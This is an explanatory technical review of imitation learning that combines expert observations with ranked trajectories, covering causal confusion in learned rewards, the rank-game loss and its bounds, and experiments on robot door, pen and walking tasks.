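### A reward that fits for the wrong reason

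The most serious danger is that the learned reward fits the rankings through a feature that only correlates with good behaviour, a problem researchers call *causal confusion*. Suppose only size matters, but the preferred box in every comparison is both large and red. The learned reward may then give higher scores to red boxes, and later score a small red box above a large blue one.

Tien, He and colleagues studied the problem under favorable conditions in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They mixed different amounts of random action into a trained policy to get 324 trajectories of varying quality, then ranked all 52,326 pairs by the true reward. The reward network had access to everything the true reward depended on, plus some irrelevant features. The tasks included Reacher, where an arm had to touch a target; Feeding, where a robot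 had to bring food to a person's mouth; and Itch Scratching, where a robot had to scratch a spot on a person's arm.

| Task | New pairs ranked correctly | Success with fitted reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The policies failed because of the fitted reward, not for lack of training. In Reacher, the fitted reward gave the failing policy a return of 45.0 and the successful one 3.4, so reinforcement learning had found behaviour that the reward scored highly. The failing policy folded the arm up and spun it as fast as it could. In the ranked trajectories, faster joint movement went with slightly higher rewards, and the network had learnt a small bonus for speed. That bonus made little difference among the recordings, but it outweighed everything else in the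 reward once the policy could spin the arm far faster than in any of them.

The feeding task failed because of a feature that was relevant to the task. Nearly all the recorded spoons approached the mouth from the front, so in the data, moving further towards the head also meant moving closer to the mouth. The network learnt "further towards the head", and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

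Adding more rankings did not reliably produce successful policies. Going from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised success in Feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%, but only from 4.0% to 10.0% in Reacher and from 0% to 1.3% in Itch Scratching. Removing the irrelevant features helped a great deal in Reacher, but someone has to know which features are irrelevant. Errors in the rankings made the policies much worse, even though the fitted reward still ranked new pairs accurately. Accuracy on new pairs is therefore a poor check on the reward, because those pairs come from the same kind of trajectories as the training pairs.

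Missing information also lowered success, which matters for learners that have only video. In one version of Feeding, the fitted reward led to success 97.3% of the time, but only 4.0% when what happened to the food was hidden. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food.

The results also help explain T-REX's success with walking robots. Tien and colleagues tested HalfCheetah too, and with the two larger sets of rankings the fitted reward roughly agreed with the true one. They attribute this to the simplicity of the task, whose reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. When a single visible feature explains nearly all of the reward, a network that learns the most obvious pattern will usually be right.

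One remedy is to ask people for a reason with each preference. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses these reasons to work out which features matter. This significantly reduced causal confusion, but it makes more work for the people doing the ranking.

Sikchi and colleagues propose another option, which is to keep using the expert's observations while the policy trains. In the experiments by Tien and colleagues, as in T-REX, the reward was fixed before policy training began, so it could not be corrected when the arm began to spin. If each new attempt is added to the data and ranked below the expert's observations, spinning soon becomes an example of bad behaviour, and the bonus for speed should shrink. The rankings still help to order the failures, while the expert's observations determine what ranks highest.

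This argument is good but not conclusive. Tien and colleagues tried a different restraint, penalizing the policy for straying from the ranked trajectories, but the policy learned to exploit the penalty too and performed even worse. Those trajectories included random flailing, so staying close to them constrains the policy much less than resembling an expert would. Sikchi and colleagues report that their method learned effective policies but not robust rewards that another learner could reuse.

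## How can one learner use both expert observations and rankings?

T-REX learns from rankings without needing an expert, while GAIfO learns from expert observations and cannot use a comparison between two failures. A learner with both kinds of data could fit a separate reward to each and add the two together. Sikchi and colleagues use a simpler method, rank-game, which treats the expert observations as another ranking. Because the expert behaves better than the learner, "expert above learner" can be combined with rankings such as "this attempt above that one", and a single reward can be fitted to all of them.

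### One list, two players

The game has two players, both of them programs. The policy player changes the policy $\pi$ to earn as much as possible under the current reward $R$. The reward player changes $R$ to fit the list of rankings, $\mathcal D$:

$$\max_\pi J(R;\pi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_R L(\mathcal D;R).$$

Here $J(R;\pi)$ is the policy's expected return under $R$, and $L$ is a loss that measures how badly $R$ fits the rankings. Each ranking compares two state visitations. If $d^j$ ranks above $d^i$, the reward satisfies the ranking when

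$$\sum_s d^i(s)\,R(s)\;\le\;\sum_s d^j(s)\,R(s),$$

so the better behaviour has to earn at least as much per step on average. When the expert's record has no actions, the reward scores single states.

Older methods fit into this scheme. For GAIL and GAIfO, the list contains one ranking, which places the expert above the current learner, and the loss pushes their average rewards as far apart as possible. For T-REX, the list contains only ranked recordings, and the loss is Bradley–Terry.

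Adversarial imitation searches for the reward under which the learner falls furthest behind the expert. Microsoft Research describes dropping this worst-case search as the main change in the ranking game, where the reward only has to put the behaviours in the right order.

### A score of 0 or *k*

The loss that Sikchi and colleagues propose is stricter than that description suggests. It gives every state in the worse behaviour a target of 0 and every state in the better behaviour a target of $k$, a number the researcher chooses. For each ranked pair, the loss is

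$$L_k = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^i}\big[R(s)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^j}\big[(R(s)-k)^2\big].$$

Suppose the only pair is the expert above the learner. A state then contributes $d^\pi(s)R(s)^2 + d^E(s)(R(s)-k)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best-fitting reward:

$$R^*(s) = \frac{k\,d^E(s)}{d^E(s)+d^\pi(s)}.$$

With $k=10$, a state that makes up 30% of the expert's visits and 10% of the learner's is worth 7.5. A state that both visit equally often is worth 5. A state that only the expert visits is worth 10, and one that only the learner visits is worth 0.

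This is $k(1-D)$, where $D$ is the output of a perfect GAIfO-style discriminator applied to single states. With only this pair on the list, the new loss therefore adds no information, but it does change the scale of the reward. GAIfO's reward, $-\log D$, grows without limit as $D$ approaches 0, while this one stays between 0 and $k$. Sikchi and colleagues argue that the scale matters because large rewards make training less smooth and small ones make good and bad actions hard to tell apart.

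### Four states in a line

Imagine four states in a row, where the learner stays in the first and the expert stays in the last. With $k=10$, the formula gives 0 for the first state and 10 for the last. It gives 0/0 for the middle two because neither the learner nor the expert has visited them, so they do not appear in the loss. A neural network will still output some number for these states, but that number depends on how the network happens to generalize.

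If the learner reaches the second state, that state then counts as learner behaviour that the expert never shows, so its reward becomes 0, the same as in the first state. The learner gets no reward for moving a third of the way to the goal, which is the same flat signal that causes problems for GAIfO.

We can now add two ranked trajectories, one that stays in the second state and a better one that stays in the third. With the learner and the expert, they form a ranking of four behaviours, which gives six pairs. The second state is better in one pair (against the learner) and worse in two, so its targets are 10, 0 and 0. The reward that fits them best is their average, about 3.3. The third state's targets are 10, 10 and 0, which average about 6.7.

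| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stays there | learner | ranked trajectory | better ranked trajectory | expert |
| Reward without the ranked trajectories | 0 | undetermined | undetermined | 10 |
| Reward with them | 0 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10 |

Every step towards the expert now increases the reward. The loss used in adversarial imitation would not do this with the same six pairs. It adds up the differences in reward between the better and worse state in each pair, which pushes every reward to its upper or lower limit. If rewards are limited to between 0 and 10, the first two states get 0 and the last two get 10, so the learner again gets no extra reward for its first step.

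The even spacing comes from the loss, though, since the person who ranked the trajectories gave only their order. The fitted reward would be the same whether the third state was nearly as good as the fourth or hardly better than the second. In practice, Sikchi and colleagues skip the pairs and give each behaviour in the chain its target directly, which produces the same reward with less computation and also lets them choose other spacings.

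The loss can even get the order wrong, because it sets a target for each state rather than for a behaviour's average reward. Suppose the expert waits in the first state 80% of the time and spends the rest in the fourth. The loss then gives the first state a reward of $8/1.8$, or about 4.4. The expert's average reward is 5.6, less than the 6.7 of the trajectory ranked just below it. Rewards of 0, 0.5, 1 and 10 for the four states would have satisfied every ranking. Sikchi and colleagues acknowledge that their loss doesn't guarantee the order. In their tests on randomly generated behaviours, it preserved nearly all rankings when there were many states but did worse as the number of rankings grew. A loss on each behaviour's average would avoid the problem, but the learner would then have to work out which states account for a behaviour's rank.

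### The training loop

The learner repeats these steps:

1. It runs its policy in the environment and stores the transitions.
2. It recalculates the rewards of its stored transitions with the current reward network and uses them to improve the policy.
3. It adds its recent attempts to the list, ranked below the expert.
4. It trains the reward network on the list until the error on a held-out tenth of the data stops falling.

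For the second step, Sikchi and colleagues use soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses old transitions and gives the policy a small reward for keeping its actions random. The learner explores only through this randomness. Unlike MobILE, the method has no bonus for visiting unfamiliar states.

On tasks of 1,000 steps, the policy gets 1,000 updates between rounds of reward training. The reward network is small, with two layers of 64 units, and its output stays between −10 and 10. When an attempt ends early, for instance because the robot falls over, the software fills the remaining steps with a special end state so that all attempts have the same length.

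*Offline rankings* stay the same throughout. They may come from a person, or from stored attempts with known rewards. The expert always goes at the top of this list too. The reward network then minimises a weighted sum,

$$\alpha\,L_k(\text{live ranking}) + (1-\alpha)\,L_k(\text{offline rankings}),$$

where the live ranking is the expert above the current learner. The experiments gave the offline rankings a weight of 0.3. Sikchi and colleagues also cut the offline trajectories into snippets of ten states and trained the total reward of each snippet towards ten times the target for one state.

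Suppose the learner in the line of four has reached the third state and stays there. The live ranking pulls the reward for that state towards 0, and the offline ranking pulls it towards 6.7. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it settles at

$$0.7\times 0 + 0.3\times 6.7 \approx 2.$$

The fourth state is still worth 10, so the learner has good reason to continue. The same calculation applies to a bad state that the rankings overrate. Once the learner starts visiting it, the live ranking lowers its reward from 6.7 to 2. This only partly corrects the error, because the overrated state still has a higher reward than one that no ranking favours.

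### Rankings made by averaging

The ranking game can also generate rankings without any extra data. It takes one of the learner's trajectories and one of the expert's and averages them state by state. With a share $\lambda$ of the expert, the new trajectory and its target are

$$\tau_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\tau_{\text{learner}} + \lambda\,\tau_{\text{expert}}, \qquad k_\lambda = \lambda k.$$

If the learner is at position 1 and the expert is at position 4, the point one third of the way from the learner to the expert is position 2, with a target of 3.3. The point two thirds of the way is position 3, with a target of 6.7. These are the same numbers that the ranked trajectories gave, obtained without anyone having to rank trajectories.

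The states themselves have to be averaged. A learner that spends two thirds of its time at position 1 and the rest at position 4 also mixes the two behaviours, but it never visits the positions in between, so their rewards would remain undetermined.

These *interpolated rankings* fill in missing information by assuming that behaviour improves steadily along a straight line from the learner to the expert. Sikchi and colleagues note that this holds if the true reward is a linear function of the state, but it can easily fail otherwise. If a wall stands between the learner and the expert, with a gap some distance to the side, the averaged positions run straight through the wall. A reward fitted to them rises as the learner pushes against the wall and gives it nothing for walking to the gap. Joint angles cause a similar problem, because averaging 350° and 10° gives 180°, which points the opposite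 way.

Someone who watches the learner's attempts can rank those that reach the gap above those that push against the wall. This ranking can't be calculated from the learner's and expert's trajectories, because it depends on how the wall affects movement. Sikchi and colleagues similarly write that automatic rankings can only make the reward easier to optimise, whereas offline rankings can reduce exploration by giving the learner information it did not have.

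Smoothing is still worth something. Where a good discriminator gives the same score to every failure, an interpolated ranking gives the reward a slope, and on simple tasks the slope may well point the right way. The experiments used five averaged trajectories per pair and put larger steps near the learner. Their targets follow

$$k_\lambda = k\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda}}{1-e^{-1}},$$

which gives 4.5 and 7.7 in the example instead of 3.3 and 6.7. The learner's first step is then worth about twice as much as its last.

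### Which player moves first

If the two players, the learner and the reward, both change a little at a time, they can cycle without settling. The reward falls in the states the learner visits, the learner moves to other states, and the reward in the old ones rises again. To address this, Sikchi and colleagues use a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which one player leads and the other follows. The follower always gives its best response, and the leader chooses with that response in mind.

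With the *policy as leader* (PAL), the reward network trains almost to completion in every round, using only the latest attempts, and then the policy changes a little. With the *reward as leader* (RAL), the reward has to change slowly, so the method keeps the learner's attempts from all earlier rounds on the list, which makes each new batch change the reward less.

In theory, the policy in RAL should train to completion after each change in the reward. That would take a great deal of practice, so Sikchi and colleagues use a moderate number of updates instead. The exact calculation for the leader would include how the follower's response changes with each of the leader's moves. They leave that term out of both versions to save computation, so the leader doesn't really look ahead in either, and the versions differ mostly in the data that the reward network sees.

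Suppose the learner spends one round in the first state, one in the second and one in the fourth, with no extra rankings. After the third round, PAL's data contain only visits to the fourth state, half by the learner and half by the expert, so its reward is 5. The other three states are not in the data, and only the network's earlier training keeps their rewards low. In RAL, the fourth state makes up a third of the learner's history, so its reward is $10/(1+\tfrac13)=7.5$, and the first two states stay at 0. RAL's long memory keeps the learner from going back to old mistakes, but it is a drawback if someone replaces the demonstrations partway through with ones for a different task, because attempts that would now count as good are still recorded as bad.

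### What the performance bound assumes

Sikchi and colleagues prove that the game leads to good imitation if both players do their jobs well. The theorem covers the game with only the live ranking. It considers a pair of policy and reward in which each is close to the best response to the other, and compares the returns of the expert and the learner under the expert's true reward, which the learner never sees. With the constants from the proof in the appendix,

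$$\big|J^E - J^{\hat\pi}\big| \;\le\; \frac{4R^E_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_\pi + 4R_{\max}\sqrt{2\epsilon_r}}{k}}.$$

- $R^E_{\max}$ is the largest true reward for one step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.
- $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward the network may output.
- $\epsilon_r$ measures the error from fitting the reward to a limited sample.
- $\epsilon_\pi$ is the policy player's error, the most that any other policy could gain over the learner's under the fitted reward.

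The proof starts from the best-fitting reward. Under this reward, the expert's average exceeds the learner's by $k\Delta$, where

$$\Delta = \frac12\sum_s \frac{\big(d^E(s)-d^\pi(s)\big)^2}{d^E(s)+d^\pi(s)}.$$

$\Delta$ is 0 when the learner and the expert visit every state equally often and 1 when they have no state in common. The learner could have chosen the expert's policy, so that policy can't beat the learner's by more than $\epsilon_\pi$ in total, or $(1-\gamma)\epsilon_\pi$ per step. Sampling errors add at most $4R_{\max}\sqrt{2\epsilon_r}$. Dividing by $k$ gives an upper bound on $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is small, the learner and the expert visit nearly the same states, so any reward that depends only on the state gives them nearly the same return.

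Increasing $k$ improves the guarantee much less than it appears to from the formula. Multiplying every fitted reward by ten multiplies $k$ by ten, but it also multiplies $\epsilon_\pi$, the amount by which the same imperfect policy falls short of the best one, by ten, so $\epsilon_\pi/k$ stays the same. Also, $k$ can't exceed $R_{\max}$, which appears in the other term.

The bound is also very loose. Take $\gamma=0.99$, $k=R_{\max}=10$ and a true reward of at most 1 per step, so that the largest possible return is 100. Even with a perfectly fitted reward, limiting the learner's loss to 10 requires an $\epsilon_\pi$ of at most 0.625. Returns under the fitted reward can be as high as 1,000, so the policy has to come within about 0.06% of that scale. If the policy is perfect instead, the same limit requires an $\epsilon_r$ of about $10^{-8}$. At the usual rate, where errors shrink with the square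 root of the sample size, that takes several quadrillion samples. (A more careful last step in the proof would make the bound four times smaller, which still leaves it far from practical.)

The important term for exploration is $\epsilon_\pi$, which includes the reward the learner misses because of what it has failed to find. For example, one learner is still in the first of the four states because it has never tried the action that leads out. The fitted reward correctly puts 10 on the last state, and a policy that walked there would collect about 970, so $\epsilon_\pi$ is about 970. By the bound, the learner trails the expert by at most 394. But it could never trail by more than 100, so the theorem is true but uninformative here.

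The bound shows that a learner imitates well once it has found a near-optimal policy for the fitted reward, but it doesn't limit how many trials that search takes. Sikchi and colleagues hypothesize that informative rankings lower $\epsilon_\pi$ by guiding the policy, and they test this by experiment. The line of four states makes the hypothesis plausible.

Sikchi and colleagues also give a bound on how far the learner is behind the expert after a given number of rounds, and this one does involve exploration. It assumes that the learner plans with a learned model of the environment, as MobILE does. The learner's loss then depends on the model's errors in the states the learner visits and the states the expert visits. The bound does not use a ranking of stored trajectories. To show that the model's errors shrink fast enough, they cite the result by Kidambi and colleagues, which relies on an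 exploration bonus. The guarantee about exploration therefore comes from the bonus, not from the rankings. The experiments by Sikchi and colleagues use neither a learned model nor a bonus.

### What extra rankings do to the goal

Rankings can also weaken the pull towards the expert. Let $d^1,\dots,d^n$ be the visitations of the ranked trajectories and $k_1,\dots,k_n$ their targets, all between 0 and $k$. The best-fitting reward is the average of the targets, weighted by how often each behaviour visits the state:

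$$R^*(s)=\frac{k\,d^E(s)+\sum_i k_i\,d^i(s)}{d^E(s)+d^\pi(s)+\sum_i d^i(s)}.$$

Sikchi and colleagues ask which target for the expert, $k_{\text{eff}}$, would have produced the same reward from the live ranking alone. Setting $R^*(s)$ equal to $k_{\text{eff}}\,d^E(s)/(d^E(s)+d^\pi(s))$ and solving gives

$$k_{\text{eff}}(s)=\frac{d^E(s)+d^\pi(s)}{d^E(s)}\cdot\frac{k\,d^E(s)+\sum_i k_i\,d^i(s)}{d^E(s)+d^\pi(s)+\sum_i d^i(s)}.$$

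The terms $k_i\,d^i(s)$ are never negative, so leaving them out can only make the right side smaller. Then $d^E(s)$ cancels, and

$$k_{\text{eff}}(s)\;\ge\;k\,\frac{d^E(s)+d^\pi(s)}{d^E(s)+d^\pi(s)+\sum_i d^i(s)}\;=\;\frac{k}{1+\dfrac{\sum_i d^i(s)}{d^E(s)+d^\pi(s)}}.$$

The loss is therefore greatest in states that the ranked trajectories visit much more often than the expert and the learner do. Suppose the expert is always in the fourth state, the learner never is, and a mediocre trajectory with a target of 3.3 spends half its time there. The lower bound is $10/1.5$, or 6.7, and the actual $k_{\text{eff}}$ is 7.8. The fourth state is less attractive because the mediocre trajectory also passed through it. $k_{\text{eff}}$ can also be larger than $k$ in other cases, because the ranked trajectories add to the reward of states that they share with the expert.

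This measure only covers states that the expert visits, so it can miss another problem. In the original line, the ranked trajectories stay in the second and third states, and $k_{\text{eff}}$ in the fourth state is exactly 10, so nothing seems to be wrong. But if the learner reaches the fourth state and stays there, like the expert, that state now has one target of 10 and one of 0, and its reward falls to 5. The third state, which only the ranked trajectories visit, still has a reward of 6.7, so the learner can earn more by going back to it.

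As it goes back, the reward for the third state falls and that for the fourth recovers. If the learner spends a share $p$ of its time in the fourth state and the rest in the third, the two rewards balance when

$$\frac{10}{1+p}=\frac{6.7}{2-p},$$

which gives $p=0.8$. The game settles with the learner spending a fifth of its time on a near miss, even though both players have done their jobs perfectly. With the offline weight of 0.3, the share on the near miss falls to about 5%.

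This example shows that $L_k$ does not guarantee that the expert's behaviour stays optimal, although Sikchi and colleagues suggest that the rankings only shape the reward and leave that behaviour optimal. A potential of the kind Ng and colleagues describe would keep it optimal, but the targets here reward the learner for every step it stays in the third state. The learners lost no final performance in the experiments, so the effect may be small in practice, and reducing the offline weight to zero late in training should remove it. Interpolated rankings do not have this problem in the example, because the averaged trajectories move to the fourth state together with the learner.

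### Rankings for a discriminator that sees actions

Taranovic, Kupcsik and colleagues (2023) combine the same two kinds of data in *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences*, but with the expert's actions available. They start from a discriminator and ask whether its scores can be made to agree with rankings. An ordinary discriminator's scores can't, because they depend on the current learner. Once the learner matches the expert, the discriminator gives every action the same score, so it can't rank one trajectory above another.

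Their discriminator estimates

$$\phi(s,a)=\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi^E(a\mid s)},$$

where $\pi^E$ is the expert's policy. The learner knows its own $\pi(a\mid s)$, so it can take that part out again. Subtracting $\phi$ from $\log \pi(a\mid s)$ leaves $\log\pi^E(a\mid s)$, which does not depend on the learner. If the expert chooses an action 80% of the time and the learner 20%, then $\phi$ is −1.39 and the corrected score is −0.22. When the learner also reaches 80%, $\phi$ rises to 0, but the corrected score is still −0.22.

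Taranovic and colleagues add up the corrected scores along each trajectory and penalise the discriminator only if a ranked pair is in the wrong order. If the better trajectory scores −12 and the worse one −10, the penalty is 2. If the better one scores −9, there is no penalty, because any lead is enough. Unlike $L_k$, this loss enforces the order without assuming any distances. They also tried the Bradley–Terry loss, which keeps pushing the two scores apart after the order is right, and found it less stable. They train the policy on $\phi$ without the correction because the corrected score made training unreliable.

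Every 5,000 steps during training, the software picks pairs of the learner's own trajectories, and a simulated judge ranks the two in each pair by the true reward. This table gives the success rate on a simulated task in which a robot arm opens a window. The imperfect demonstration comes from a half-trained policy.

| New rankings every 5,000 steps | No demonstration | One imperfect demonstration | One expert demonstration |
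|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.7% | 55% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 75% | 76.7% |
| 10 | 71.7% | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| 20 | 98.3% | 100% | 96.7% |

A learner does much better with a demonstration and a few rankings than with either alone, and with rankings even a poor demonstration is nearly as useful as an expert one. This can take a lot of labelling, though. At 20 rankings every 5,000 steps, the learner needs 4,000 rankings for a million steps of practice, and it needs them during training. The ranking game can work with a small set that someone ranked in advance.

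The correction is also hard to apply to observations. Without the expert's actions, a discriminator compares how often the learner and the expert visit each state. Removing the learner's part from that comparison requires $d^\pi(s)$, the probability that the learner visits state $s$. The learner's policy gives the probability of each action, but the learner can only estimate $d^\pi(s)$ from its own attempts.

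## Did rankings solve tasks that expert observations alone could not?

No theorem shows that stored rankings reduce the number of trials a learner needs, so the claim depends on experiments. The most important experiments use two simulated tasks that, according to Sikchi and colleagues, no earlier method could learn from observations.

### A door and a pen

In the first task, which comes from a collection of simulated robot tasks called robosuite, a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper has to open a door. In the second, Adroit, a simulated hand with 24 joints, has to turn a pen to point in a given direction. Successful attempts are rare in both tasks.

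The expert was a soft actor-critic agent trained on the true reward until it stopped improving. For the offline rankings, Sikchi and colleagues took ten random attempts from the training history of a soft actor-critic agent that had the true reward, and ranked them by that reward. Adding the expert at the top gave eleven behaviours and 55 ranked pairs without a human judge.

Six competing methods learned from the expert's states without rankings: BCO, GAIfO, DACfO, OPOLO, f-IRL and IQ-Learn. DACfO is a version of GAIfO that reuses old transitions. OPOLO also reuses them and adds an inverse dynamics model to stabilize training. f-IRL fits a reward that brings the learner's state visitation closer to the expert's. IQ-Learn learns the value of each action directly, without fitting a reward.

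In the learning curves Sikchi and colleagues report, only the ranking game with the ten ranked trajectories solved the tasks. The rival methods failed even with more expert data. The ranking game also failed when it had only interpolated rankings. Its learner often dropped the pen and could not open the door. T-REX failed with 10, 20 and 50 ranked trajectories.

Microsoft Research calls this "a first in imitation learning with expert observations alone", which is misleading because it acknowledges in the same article that the rankings were essential. The comparison within the ranking game is still good evidence that the ten trajectories made the difference, but what they contributed is much less clear.

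### Walking robots without stored rankings

The ranking game also did well on simulated walking and running robots, but those tests used no offline rankings. Each learner had one expert trajectory and two million steps of practice. In this table, a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100. The "older loss" rows come from an ablation that tested how much the choice of loss matters. Sikchi and colleagues kept the ranking game's training scheme but used the loss from adversarial imitation.

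| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCO | 20.1 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 3.9 |
| GAIfO | 81.1 | 13.5 | 83.8 | 20.1 | 3.9 |
| DACfO | 94.7 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 86.5 | 19.3 |
| OPOLO | 89.6 | 88.9 | 79.2 | 93.4 | 24.9 |
| f-IRL | 97.5 | 96.1 | 101.2 | 71.2 | 77.9 |
| Older loss, policy as leader | 86.5 | 90.7 | 75.6 | 82.4 | 94.5 |
| Older loss, reward as leader | 92.3 | 96.8 | 94.4 | 78.1 | 91.3 |
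| Ranking game, policy as leader | 87.1 | 94.1 | 93.9 | 98.9 | 96.8 |
| Ranking game, reward as leader | 99.3 | 101.1 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 94.5 |

The ranking game's largest lead over rival methods is on Humanoid, the most complicated robot, where it scored 96.8 with the policy as leader. But the older loss reached 94.5 in the same training scheme, and both scores varied by about 3 points between runs. So most of the lead must come from parts of the training other than the loss, such as how often the reward and the policy change.

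The new loss made more difference on Walker2d and Ant, where it raised the score by 18 and 17 points with the policy as leader. It also reduced the practice needed. Sikchi and colleagues suggest that fitting fixed targets is easier than pushing the expert's and learner's average rewards apart. This benefit comes from the formula, since both losses can use the fact that the expert is better than the learner.

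Interpolated rankings made training steadier and somewhat faster, but Sikchi and colleagues count them among the smaller improvements and credit most of the gain to the new loss, the range of the reward and the timing of the updates. Of the targets they tried, $k=10$ worked best. Updating the policy too many times between changes to the reward slowed learning.

Another experiment compared the two choices of leader by changing the task after 100,000 steps. The policy-as-leader version adapted faster when new expert recordings showed Hopper hopping backwards, while the reward-as-leader version recovered faster when Hopper became 20% heavier.

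None of these tests measures the value of ranking stored attempts, so the only evidence that such rankings reduce exploration comes from the door and pen tasks.

### Was exploration the obstacle?

Sikchi and colleagues say only that the rival methods' failure can "potentially" be attributed to exploration and to how rarely attempts succeed. They produced the expert by training soft actor-critic on the true reward, and its random exploration was enough to learn both tasks, which supports part of this explanation. The ranking game's learner explores the same way, so it could probably have found the right actions with a better reward, which rankings may have supplied.

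However, the ten ranked trajectories came from an agent that had already done much of the exploring, by practising with the true reward until it had learnt the task. If one in ten of its stored attempts succeeded, a random sample of ten would include at least one success about 65% of the time. If half succeeded, the figure would be 99.9%. The ranked trajectories may therefore have shown the learner more ways to open the door, as well as how to tell near misses from worse failures.

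The ranked trajectories reduce the second agent's search only after the first agent has finished its own, so the two together need more trial and error than the first agent alone. The first agent also needed the true reward, which imitation is supposed to make unnecessary. The result still has some value because rankings might come from a source that requires less effort, but the experiment does not measure a saving in total practice.

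The choice of rival methods is another weakness, because none of the six had an exploration bonus like MobILE's, which made a clear difference in the tests by Kidambi and colleagues. A learner with a bonus might also have failed on the door task, but without that test we can't conclude that expert observations alone were insufficient.

### Why did mostly wrong rankings still help?

Sikchi and colleagues also tested the effect of mistakes in the rankings by reversing a growing share of the comparisons between snippets of the ranked trajectories. On the door task, the policy-as-leader version still performed nearly as well as the expert with 60% of the comparisons reversed.

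This is surprisingly robust, because when 60% of the comparisons are reversed, the labels favour the worse snippet on average. On Hopper, T-REX tolerated only about 15% of pairs being in the wrong order.

Sikchi and colleagues again argue that the rankings only shape the reward. That could explain why wrong rankings did no lasting harm, but not why they helped. The learner failed on this task with no offline rankings and succeeded with rankings that were mostly wrong, so something other than the order of those snippets must have been useful.

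Much of the correct ranking may have survived. The offline loss sets targets for single states as well as for snippets, and the description of the test mentions reversing only the snippets. If the targets for single states stayed the same, they still gave the reward good guidance. "60% noise" could also mean that the software gave 60% of the comparisons a random label instead of reversing them. Half of those labels would then be right by chance, so 70% of all the comparisons would be correct.

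Another possibility is that the ranked trajectories help because of the states they contain, almost regardless of their order. Imagine again the four states in a line, with the learner in the first, the expert in the last and a ranked trajectory in each of the two between. With every comparison correct, the rewards are 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10. Now suppose that 60% of the comparisons between the two ranked trajectories are reversed, while those with the learner and the expert stay correct. The average targets become

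$$0,\qquad \frac{10+6+0}{3}\approx 5.3,\qquad \frac{10+4+0}{3}\approx 4.7,\qquad 10.$$

The learner still gains by taking its first step. If it then stays in the second state, the live ranking lowers the reward there to $0.3\times5.3$, or about 1.6, with the weights from the experiments. The third state is still worth 4.7, so the learner has a reason to move on even though most of the labels point the wrong way.

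In this example, the trajectories mark out a path to the goal and the live ranking keeps the learner moving along it. T-REX has no live ranking, so a learner that reached the overrated second state could stay there. This fits T-REX's failure on both tasks, although its fixed reward could have gone wrong in other ways. If the door task worked like this example, having states from an agent that had learnt to open the door mattered more than ranking them correctly.

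### Experiments that could separate the causes

A few changes to the door experiment would help to distinguish between these explanations.

| Change | If the learner succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Add successful attempts, including their actions, to the learner's stored transitions, but base the reward on the expert's states alone | Finding the actions was the main obstacle | The reward or the policy training was at fault |
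| Replace the ranked trajectories with an exploration bonus | Expert observations were enough, given better exploration | That bonus was not enough to replace the trajectories |
| Keep the ten trajectories but put them in random order | Their states helped more than their order | The order was essential |
| Rank only attempts that never opened the door | Comparing failures is enough | The learner probably needed more examples of success |
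| Give the rival methods the expert's actions | The missing actions caused much of the failure | The failure had another cause |

The first change would test the exploration claim most directly. Soft actor-critic can learn from transitions that another agent collected, so it would no longer have to discover the successful actions itself. If it still could not open the door, exploration would be a poor explanation for the original failure. The random order would test the value of the ranking just as directly, and would require no more resources than the original experiment.

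Other studies suggest that missing actions are only part of the problem. Ablett, Chan and Kelly (2023), in *Learning from Guided Play*, found that adversarial imitation can get stuck on robot manipulation even when the learner has the expert's actions. The learner's policy can resemble the expert's closely enough to score well with the discriminator without completing the task. When they added expert demonstrations of simpler exploratory tasks, the learner did much better than with ordinary adversarial imitation or behaviour cloning.

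Taranovic and colleagues come closer to testing exploration and rankings separately. Before the main training, their learners practised reaching as many different states as possible. On six tasks, including opening a door, a learner with one expert demonstration and no rankings still stopped improving early, with a low success rate. Adding rankings let it learn every task. Exploring before training was not enough without rankings, though this differs from receiving an exploration bonus throughout training.

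They also varied the number of demonstrations on the window-opening task. The table gives success rates without rankings and with one new ranking every 5,000 steps.

| Number of demonstrations | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, no rankings | 55% | 70% | 88.3% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| Expert, with rankings | 76.7% | 70% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Imperfect, no rankings | 6.7% | 28.3% | 26.7% | 30% | 28.3% |
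| Imperfect, with rankings | 75% | 58.3% | 86.7% | 95% | 91.7% |

This small number of rankings made little difference when the learner had five or more expert demonstrations, but it helped a great deal when the demonstrations were imperfect. Extra demonstrations could not replace the rankings in that case. The rankings seem to have helped mainly by showing the learner what was better than the behaviour it had to copy, which is a different benefit from helping it find the actions for a goal that an expert has already shown.

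### Doors opened without rankings

Later work has shown that a learner can open a door from observations without rankings. These tests use a different simulation, in which the Adroit hand unlatches a door and pulls it open, so they do not repeat the robosuite experiment. They are still good evidence that opening a door does not always require rankings.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Prehensile Dexterity by Imitating and Emulating State-only Observations*, used 200 recordings of an expert's hand and the objects it moved. Their method, CIMER, works in two stages:

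1. It fits a model of how the hand and the object move together in the recordings, and uses the model to generate a reference motion for each new attempt.
2. It practises in the simulator and adjusts the hand's motion so that the object follows the reference.

The reward at each step is

$$e^{-k_h\|\bar h-h\|^2}+e^{-k_o\|\bar o-o\|^2}+b.$$

Here $\bar h$ and $\bar o$ are the actual states of the hand and object, $h$ and $o$ are the reference states, $k_h$ and $k_o$ set how quickly each reward falls with distance, and $b$ is a bonus for keeping the object close to its reference. The formula rewards imitating the recorded motion and includes no ranking or special reward for opening the door.

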